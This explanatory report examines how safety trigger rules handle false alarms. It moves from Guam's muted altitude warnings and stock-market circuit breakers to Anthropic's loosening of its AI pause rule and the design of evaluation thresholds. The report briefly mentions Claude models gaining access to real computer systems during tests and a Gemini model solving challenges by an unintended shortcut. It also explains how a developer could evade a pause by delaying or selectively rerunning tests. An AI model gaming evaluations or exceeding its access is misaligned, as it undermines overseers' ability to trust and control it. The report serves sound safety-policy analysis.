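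After another crash in 1994, the FAA reviewed the settings at 190 facilities, including Guam in July 1995. It told the board that it had completed the review and checked the alignment of the warning areas around the runways. The restriction at Guam remained in place after this review too.

A survey at ten facilities after the Guam crash suggests that such a temporary change could last because nobody was clearly responsible for the rule or for ending the change. Air traffic staff gave different answers about who had the authority to adjust the settings, and most remembered only an overview of the system from their initial training. The NTSB also reports that specialists had no standard for adapting the settings to a particular site.

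#### What the restored system cost

The FAA restored the warning system at Guam on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash. The agency first adjusted the settings to reduce nuisance alarms, but the system still produced about 18 a day while work on it continued. That is one every 80 minutes, or an eighth of the maximum rate in EEMUA's target for a plant operator in steady running. The rate before the restriction may have been much higher.

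If a controller needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, 18 alarms a day take nine minutes. Over ten years, staff would spend about 550 hours checking nearly 66,000 nuisance alarms. Checking every alarm would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one crash in that time. The harder problem is keeping controllers attentive when almost every alarm is false, so better settings mattered as well as restoring the system.

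The FAA also recertified the warning system at 193 sites, flight-tested it at 23 of them, and made this flight test part of approving any new radar. It began setting up central oversight of changes to the software. These measures addressed both the false alarms and the way staff had changed the rule in response. A later accident summary, the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the restriction to "reliability concerns".

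### Stock-market halts in China and the United States

A stock market *circuit breaker* automatically stops trading when prices move too far in a day. The pause is meant to give traders time to find information and reconsider, so that panic doesn't cause more panic. The index that triggers the halt has almost no measurement error, but it is a poor proxy for panic because prices can also fall sharply when bad news has made companies worth less.

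#### Four days in China

China introduced its circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a market crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent stopped it for the rest of the day.

The rule closed the market early on 4 January, the first trading day it was in force. After the 15-minute halt, the index reached the second limit in about six minutes. On 7 January, the first halt came about 13 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the index reached the second limit within a couple of minutes, and the market closed before ten in the morning. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

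The commission said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls, but that it had done more harm than good. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which nearing a limit pushes prices further towards it. A trader who sees the index down 6 percent knows that another one-point fall will prevent selling until the next day. Selling immediately avoids that risk, but pushes the index closer to the limit and gives other traders more reason to sell.

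The rule made this problem worse by setting the two limits only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, the market was already close to a shutdown for the day. The first limit was also low for such a volatile market, since the index had repeatedly fallen by more than 5 percent in 2015.

Other causes could explain at least part of the selling. China's currency was falling, economic news was weak, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Share prices rose on 8 January, the first day without the circuit breaker, but investors still had reasons to sell, and the index lost about a fifth of its value over the month.

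#### Three decades of revision in the United States

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987. They have since changed the limits that trigger a halt and how long halts last.

| Rule in force | First halt | Later halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250-point fall in the Dow, one hour | 400 points, two hours |
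| October 1997 | 350 points, 30 minutes | 550 points, one hour |
| From April 1998 | 10% fall in the Dow, up to one hour | 20%, up to two hours; 30%, rest of the day |
| From 2013 | 7% fall in the S&P 500, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes; 20%, rest of the day |

The early limits were fixed numbers of points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. A fall of 250 points was about 12 percent of the Dow in 1988. By October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only about 4.5 percent. The exchanges had raised the limit earlier that year, but not by enough to keep up with the market.

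On the afternoon of 27 October 1997, the Dow fell to the first limit, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second limit, which closed the market early. The next day, the Dow recovered more than half of the loss. Many people concluded that the halts had been unnecessary and had encouraged a rush to sell, much as critics later argued in China. The exchanges responded by replacing the point limits with percentages and making the first one more than twice as high.

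The higher limit later proved too high for a different kind of crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 percent from its previous close, much of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. This didn't trigger the market-wide halt, because the first limit was 10 percent. Exchanges and regulators, who had loosened the rule after an apparent false alarm, responded to this apparent miss by adding limits for individual shares, lowering the first market-wide limit to 7 percent and shortening the halt.

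The revised rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index never reached the second limit. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Regulators still made the rule permanent in 2022, so frequent use alone had not discredited it.

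The current American rule and the other country's former rule both start with a 15-minute halt. The American rule leaves six percentage points before the next limit instead of two, and reaching that limit triggers another short halt instead of ending the day's trading. Traders under the American rule therefore have much less reason to rush to sell when the market reopens.

### Why some rules survived

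These four cases were chosen because investigators wrote about them, so they can't show how often false alarms lead people to weaken a rule. Milford Haven and Guam are well known because something went badly wrong, and there was probably no inquiry when officials muted a nuisance alarm and nothing happened.

After the Guam crash, the FAA's checks found that all but 2 of the 192 altitude-warning systems in service were working properly. A separate system at Aspen, Colorado, was out of service because the mountains set off so many false alerts. A test flight later found a previously unknown muted area at Florence, South Carolina, and a survey of ten facilities found altitudes set wrongly at three. Muting on the scale of Guam therefore seems to have been rare, but smaller faults were more common than the first count suggested.

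The table compares the cases, with the two countries' market halts listed separately.

| Rule | Quality of the reading | Cost of each alarm or halt | Who could change the rule | Did a halt add to the danger? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery alarms | Many true but unhelpful, one valve reading wrong | Small alone, severe in a flood | The plant's owner | No automatic halt | New guidance after the explosion |
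| Reactor shutdowns | Several sensors that vote | Often days of lost output | The owner, with the regulator's approval for licence limits | Slightly, through stress on equipment | Kept, and became rarer |
| Guam altitude warning | Badly fitted to the terrain | Seconds of attention | Local, regional and technical staff, with no record | No halt | Muted, then restored after the crash |
| Chinese market halt | Exact index, poor proxy for panic | Up to a day's trading | The national regulator, overnight | Probably | Dropped after four days |
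| American market halts | Exact index, poor proxy for panic | 15 minutes to a day's trading | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | Disputed in 1997, little sign in 2020 | Revised and kept |

Better sensors helped reactors, but sensor quality can't explain the difference between the two stock markets, because both used accurate indexes with the same proxy error. People also didn't simply drop the most burdensome rules. Officials muted the system at Guam even though a false alarm took only seconds to check, while automatic shutdown stayed in place at reactors even though a scram could cost millions of dollars.

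How easily the rule can be changed seems to matter more. A reactor owner who wanted fewer shutdowns couldn't quietly raise the trip limits, so fixing the pumps was often the practical choice. The high cost of a scram then encouraged repairs that made the plant safer. At Guam, staff could solve their problem by changing a setting, without recording the change or scheduling a review.

An outside regulator doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. China's regulator abandoned its own trading-halt rule overnight, and may have been right to, since the halt appeared to encourage the selling it was meant to calm. A slower process would have left a harmful rule in force for longer. Unlike reactors, traders and AI developers can respond to a limit before they reach it. An AI pause rule could therefore have a similar fault if a developer rushed to finish training or release a model before the next test.

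The Guam case fits the critics' argument best, because officials muted an alarm in response to nuisance alarms and a real danger then arrived. But that alarm left the response to people. The reactor rule is much closer to a hard trigger, and it stayed in force through years of frequent, expensive shutdowns.

Pauses under a voluntary rule at an AI company would be expensive, like halts at a nuclear plant, and the company could change the rule itself, as at Guam. It would therefore have a strong motive to loosen the limit and an easy way to do so. This makes the reactor record weak evidence that a voluntary rule would last, but better evidence of what a rule might achieve if the company needed someone else's approval to change it.

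## Did an AI company loosen its pause rule for these reasons?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a voluntary pause rule for more than two years, until the company dropped most of the rule in February 2026. Anthropic published its reasons, which makes this a good test of the critics' argument. Unclear test results contributed to the decision, but Anthropic had never paused under the rule, so fatigue from needless pauses can't have been a cause.

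### How the rule worked

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023. It paired levels of capability with groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the rule as it stood in May 2025. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The rule worked in five steps:

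1. Anthropic tested a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one tested, or if six months of improvements had accumulated.
2. Staff had to make a convincing case that the model was well below the threshold. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that case.
3. If the case failed, Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and ASL-3 safeguards became due.
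4. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to use temporary measures that were equally protective. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. Anthropic had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

Anthropic therefore had to pause training only if it could not rule out the danger and its security was behind schedule. The response was fixed in advance, but people judged the evidence, so the rule was only partly a hard trigger. A footnote also let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

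#### The first loosening

Anthropic's original policy was closer to a hard trigger because it required tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 2.0, in October 2024, explaining that such tests might miss new risks or be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". The second reason is a worry about false alarms, and Anthropic acted on it before any model had crossed a limit.

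In the same revision, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help became a checkpoint for more testing instead of a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic made this change because it had decided that the original level of ability wasn't dangerous enough to need ASL-3. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer because it couldn't predict how large the buffer should be.

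These changes fit the critics' argument fairly well, although the false alarms were only expected. But version 2.0 also put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. It counted an unclear result as crossing the limit, whereas a fixed test may leave a model with such a result below it. This makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely.

### The activation of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that the model's biological risk was low, though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

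The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. Other safeguards made it harder to steal the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. No pause was necessary, and Anthropic (2026) later judged that it had been able to put ASL-3 in place on its own and at a reasonable cost.

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had just narrowed the security standard. From 14 May 2025, version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may be right, but the training pause depended on this standard, and Anthropic relaxed the standard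 in the month it had to be met. As with xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, the exception appeared at the same time as the need for it, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

#### Was it a false alarm?

The activation was a false alarm if Opus 4 couldn't significantly help a novice make a weapon. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can check whether AI helps novices with similar but safe laboratory work.

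Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

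The result is only weak evidence of a false alarm, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had doubled the chance of success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take roughly 640 people.

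The result still favours a small effect over a large one, because it is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the success rate. If those two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a doubling is now a little under 30 percent.

Another problem with the trial is proxy error, because Anthropic's threshold concerns attackers with funding and up to a year, whereas the novices had one summer. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the result, none of which the trial measured.

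Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results were ambiguous. The announcement didn't name the trial, but Hong and colleagues' study is a likely match because it is a large randomised trial with an unclear result.

By then, Anthropic already had more capable models than the ones in the trial. Anthropic wrote that its newer models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from them was low. It also wrote that passing such tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but more powerful models appear before the trials finish.

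The activation was therefore probably either a false alarm or an early one. It was a false alarm if no later Claude model can ever give novices significant help. If one can, the safeguards were in place before the danger, and Anthropic had time to improve them.

Either way, activating the safeguards was reasonable. Suppose a biological attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as the safeguards cost. By the earlier formula, the safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 0.1 percent, and Anthropic had no evidence to show it was lower. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, is less certain that the safeguards were worth the effort, since the same people could have worked on other risks.

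### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic called its situation after May 2025 a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is too capable for its developer to show that it is safe, but the developer can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic had already warned in Version 2.2 of a "substantial period" like this, but it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected.

A model is in the zone when its chance of being dangerous is high enough that its developer should add safeguards, but too low for governments and rival companies to act. If those thresholds were 1 percent and 80 percent, any model between them would be in the zone. Better tests would move models out of it, but Anthropic spent nine months looking for better evidence in biology and its models were still in the zone.

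The ambiguity mattered because Anthropic had planned to adopt safeguards at each threshold, publish the evidence, and then press other companies and governments to follow. An announcement that it couldn't rule out a danger was a weak basis for persuading them.

The same difficulty appeared with the lower of two thresholds for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. The company added that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those judgements alone.

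Two weeks later, as Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below that threshold, it removed the threshold from its policy. Version 3.0 kept only one threshold for AI research, at the level of the old higher one. The change probably avoided little disruption, because crossing the lower threshold required only ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had controlled the risk from models pursuing harmful goals.

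### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic split its old commitments into measures it would take regardless of what others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons:

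- The zone of ambiguity weakened its public case that the risks were serious.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to require the same safeguards of everyone.
- A single company would find the safeguards at higher levels very hard to provide. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

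Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts the most weight on competition. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was loosening the rule because of a pause it expected and perhaps could never have ended alone.

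The new policy still contains two promises to delay, both limited to models capable enough to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Anthropic has no duty to wait if rivals are close behind and at least one of them can't make such an argument, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

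Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of publication. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company will grade itself on but is not bound to meet.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 activation, so the activation can't have prompted him to start, although what followed gave him more evidence. He sees the rewrite mainly as correcting a design flaw and makes three main arguments for it.

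#### A pause that nobody believes in

Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince others that they are dangerous. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone during that period, most people would see it as "crying wolf", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Some of those rivals are close enough behind to treat a pause as an opportunity.

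Karnofsky worries that outsiders would dismiss the first alarm, even if it were true, because the evidence behind it was weak. This differs from alarm fatigue, the fourth link in the critics' argument, so the hospital and laboratory studies of repeated alarms don't test his concern.

The cost formula from earlier shows why he could accept the ASL-3 safeguards but oppose a pause. Suppose the costs are 1,000 units for a missed danger, 1 unit for safeguards and 200 units for a pause of several years. The table gives the probability of danger needed to justify each response.

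| Response | Share of the harm it prevents | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | All | 0.1% |
| Long pause | All | 17% |
| Long pause while rivals continue | A quarter | 44% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, it should add the safeguards and keep working. A rule that requires a years-long pause on the same evidence will look unreasonable to the people who have to obey it.

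Karnofsky thought such a pause was a real possibility. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Many people read the old policy as requiring the company to protect its models from state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

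#### Pressure on the people who judge the evidence

Second, Karnofsky argues that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

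Nobody outside the company can easily check whether it loosened its pause rule for these reasons. This kind of pressure may influence an assessment without anyone lying. An assessor might ask for one more test after a worrying result but not after a reassuring one, or resolve each doubtful point in the model's favour.

Dismissing scores has an effect similar to raising the limit. If assessors in the invented 200-question test found reasons to dismiss any score below 13 answers, the detection rate would fall from 90 to 65 percent, although the written limit would still be 10.

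Critics who worry about false alarms expect a drastic response to produce too many pauses, but Karnofsky's account suggests that it may produce too few, because it gives the company a strong reason not to conclude that a threshold has been crossed. The problem is worst when people have to interpret the evidence, as they did under Anthropic's rule. A fixed numerical limit reduces the problem, though staff would still choose how to run the test.

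#### Goals that people can reach

The third argument is that a commitment motivates staff only if they think they can meet it. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks the company would not have managed it without something very like the policy.

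He saw no such urgency about ASL-4. The goals were so distant that staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, where the penalty for missing them is embarrassment.

Karnofsky accepts that it might sometimes be right for a company to pause alone. He objects to promising it in advance, because he doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions. They would depend on the political situation and on who found the evidence convincing, as well as on the model.

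### The replies

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two researchers at the policy institute GovAI, at first reacted badly to the change but later became more favourable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they consider three choices the company had. It could keep the promise and pause, but fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little to the total risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

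They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptably high but defends the release anyway.

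Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have promised more without risking a ruinous pause. For example, it could have required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, or set a minimum budget for its safety goals. Outside review of the Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so the company will mostly be reviewing its own work.

#### Did the promise ever bind anyone?

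Other critics object that a company's promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Version 2.2 let Anthropic's board change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Neither is a regulator, and neither needed anyone else's agreement.

The escape clause had also become broader. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Many people nevertheless understood the pause as a firm promise, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

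He replies, fairly, that changing the policy was far from easy, since it took a year of work. The policy also led Anthropic to build safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected. But only the pause at higher levels would have been really expensive, and Anthropic removed it before having to carry it out. The critics therefore describe the pause accurately but are too harsh on the rest of the policy.

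### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The revisions didn't restore the old pause commitment, but they weakened the impression that the company had given up pausing. Version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in such cases. That summer, Anthropic voluntarily paused part of its training after its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests.

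Three of the four revisions also rewrote a threshold. The threshold for AI research changed twice. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress.

In an example from Anthropic, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, and because the gains compound, the total is 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might add far less, since they also need computers for their experiments.

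Version 3.4 then addressed a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the test based on the pace of progress. A second test still applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

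The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.0 covered significant help with weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has also covered weapons as harmful as COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly a clarification but presented the threshold changes in versions 3.3 and 3.4 as revisions. All of these changes may well be improvements, and they show how hard it is to set a limit in advance for an ability that nobody has seen yet. None of them followed a declared threshold crossing, so false alarms can't explain them.

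### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and both said before Anthropic's version 3.0 that competitors' actions might affect their safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. A year later, version 3.0 similarly distinguished recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own commitments.

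Neither company could have copied version 3.0, though Anthropic's own escape clause predated both provisions. The shared concern was losing ground to less careful rivals.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their commitments. xAI dropped its two numerical limits four months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced it. OpenAI did the opposite in practice by calling halts later in 2026.

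### How well does the case fit the critics' argument?

The table compares Anthropic's experience with each link in the argument.

| Link | What happened at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Scores are noisy | Largely true, but the main problem was that tests were poor proxies for danger |
| The trigger fires needlessly | One precautionary activation, possibly false or early, and no pause |
| Needless pauses are costly | ASL-3 was affordable, but staff expected a pause at higher levels to be very expensive |
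| People stop responding | No sign of this, and the ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place |
| The company loosens its limits | It did, before any pause and before any confirmed danger |

Anthropic went from unclear evidence to a looser pause rule without the series of false alarms that is supposed to lead from one to the other. Its managers could foresee the downsides of a pause without experiencing one, whereas a nurse learns to distrust a monitor by responding to its false alarms.

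Anthropic's case is in one way worse for pause rules than the critics' argument, because it suggests a developer might abandon its rule even if it avoided every false alarm. Conclusive tests would have removed only one of the company's three stated reasons for loosening its rule. Even with proof that a model was dangerous, Anthropic would still have faced competitors that continued development and a security standard it couldn't meet alone. Proof might have helped it persuade governments to act, but the company couldn't have been sure of that.

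Anthropic has an interest in how its motives are seen, and a company that wanted to avoid an expensive pause for commercial reasons could have given the same three explanations. Karnofsky's description of the pressure on assessors is more persuasive than the rest because it reflects poorly on his own employer. It also identifies a problem that a count of false alarms would not include, which is that a severe rule can discourage the people who apply it from finding that a model has crossed the limit.

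## Which trigger designs cut false alarms without missing real danger?

Raising a limit prevents false alarms but lets dangerous models through more often. A developer can reduce both errors by collecting more evidence before it pauses. Some ways of collecting it work much better than others, and a developer that wants to avoid a pause can exploit each of them.

### Confirming an alarm

In the invented example, 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and the 200-question test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 8 percent of harmless ones. If the developer runs two independent tests with these rates and pauses only when a model crosses the limit on both, it will pause for 81 percent of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.9) and about 0.6 percent of harmless ones (0.08 × 0.08).

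The developer could instead run three tests and pause if the model crosses the limit on at least two, much as reactors combine their sensors. If the chance of crossing is *x* on each test, the chance of at least two crossings is 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³. That is 97 percent for a dangerous model and 1.8 percent for a harmless one.

The next table gives averages for 1,000 models. The last column counts a missed danger as 20 needless pauses.

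| Crossings needed to pause | Share of alarms that are true | Needless pauses | Missed dangers | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 37% | 76 | 5 | about 180 |
| 1 of 2 | 25% | 146 | 0.5 | about 160 |
| 2 of 2 | 87% | 6 | 9.5 | about 200 |
| 2 of 3 | 74% | 17 | 1.4 | about 45 |

Pausing a model only if it crosses the limit on both of two tests almost eliminates needless pauses. But this rule misses nearly twice as many dangerous models as a single test does, so its total losses are slightly higher. A model that crosses the limit on the first test and passes the second still has a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. Under the losses assumed here, a pause is worthwhile when that chance is above about 5 percent, so the rule clears the model too soon.

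Triggering a pause when two out of three tests indicate danger is much better at avoiding both false alarms and missed dangers. It requires only modest extra testing because the developer needs the third test only when the first two disagree, which happens for about 15 percent of models.

If chance is the only source of error, combining the three tests into one works even better. A 600-question test with a limit of 30 answers detects 98 percent of dangerous models and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent. Voting is less accurate because it doesn't account for how far each score was from the limit. Voting is more useful when the tests measure different things and the developer can't sensibly add up their scores.

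#### Retesting only after a bad result

A developer might save money by running the second and third tests only after a model fails the first. The rule still requires two failed tests out of three, so the later tests can cancel an alarm, but a dangerous model that passes the first test is never tested again. Detection falls from 97 to 89 percent, and the developer misses 5 or 6 dangerous models per 1,000 models tested instead of 1 or 2.

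Unlimited retests are worse. If a single pass clears a model, a dangerous model that set off the alarm has a 41 percent chance of being cleared within five retests. The rule should fix the number of tests in advance, give every model at least two, and count every valid result. It should also define what makes a result invalid, or the developer could discard a bad score over a fault it would have overlooked in a good one.

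#### When the tests share a flaw

All these gains depend on the tests making independent errors. The table shows how the two confirmation rules perform if half of each test's errors have a cause that affects every test, such as a grader that misreads certain refusals.

| Errors with a shared cause | 2 of 2: detection and false-alarm rates | 2 of 3: detection and false-alarm rates | Share of alarms that are true |
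|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% and 0.6% | 97% and 1.8% | 87% or 74% |
| Half | 85% and 4.2% | 94% and 4.5% | about 52% under either rule |
| All | 90% and 8% | 90% and 8% | 37% under either rule |

If tests share all their errors, three provide no more information than one. Repeating a test with new questions doesn't fix a biased grader or a poor proxy, so the confirming test should be of a different kind. After a model does well on written questions about hacking, for example, the developer could ask it to attack a simulated network.

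### Two limits instead of one

Long tests and expert assessments are expensive, so a developer may want to reserve them for doubtful cases. It can set a low threshold that triggers further testing and a higher one that triggers a pause.

In the invented test, a score of 13 or more answers could start a pause immediately, and a score of 8 to 12 could lead to a longer test with 1,000 new questions and a limit of 50. Of the 50 dangerous models in 1,000, the developer would stop work on about 33 immediately and another 16 after the longer test. It would miss 1 or 2, compared with 5 under a single limit of 10 answers, and would pause needlessly about 8 times instead of 76. About 250 of the 1,000 models would need the longer test.

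The weak point is the time between the two tests, when a developer that doesn't want to pause can draw out the longer test while people keep using the model. Some confirming tests are also inherently slow, as Anthropic found with laboratory trials.

A holding measure can limit harm while the longer test runs. The developer might freeze access at its current level, or stop training if the danger lies in what the model could do during training. OpenAI did something similar when it put Astra under stricter controls before confirming the Critical level. The rule should also set a deadline for the test, after which the pause begins automatically, so that the developer can't avoid the pause by delaying.

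#### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Limits that trigger more scrutiny are common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes such limits in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model that reaches one may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one of the clearest two-stage designs. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, defines Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. An alert threshold gives early warning of a critical level. It can depend on test results, expert opinion or other information, so it isn't always a number.

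After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. Most plans will add safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.

Neither stage triggers an automatic pause. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google can't release it externally until an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can continue developing the model without that approval. It must still protect the model's weights adequately, but it may judge its security adequate because it matches what others provide for similar models.

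Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates the two stages. The model first attempted 12 hard hacking challenges, each testing a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. It solved 11, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this put it over the alert threshold. Testers gave it 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. They also counted two challenges it had solved through an unintended shortcut, because experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

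These choices make an alert more likely, which is reasonable when an alert leads only to more testing. The next test instead had 13 challenges that simulated complete attacks, in which the model had to find a target, break in, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

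The second test was more realistic, but it could still miss a dangerous model. If the 13 challenges are a random sample of similar attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would have about a 5 percent chance of completing none of them. A human attacker might also need help with only one or two steps, and the model did well on single steps in the first test. A test of complete attacks could therefore miss some of the help that the critical level is meant to cover.

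The alert stayed active for later models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, quotes the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The card reports that the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and triggered another alert, but did not reach the critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describe smaller models that Google judged no more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas its framework covers. Google could have relied on the older model's results, but it ran extra hacking tests on both smaller models because of the earlier alerts, and found both below the critical level.

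| Model | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking alert | Google judged it below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Hacking alert, and an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Google could not at first rule out the critical level for CBRN, but later did |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Hacking alert | A harder test, with safeguards kept |
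| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking alert | Below the critical level, with safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, May and July 2026 | Alerts from earlier Gemini 3 models | Extra hacking tests, and stronger safeguards for 3.6 Flash |
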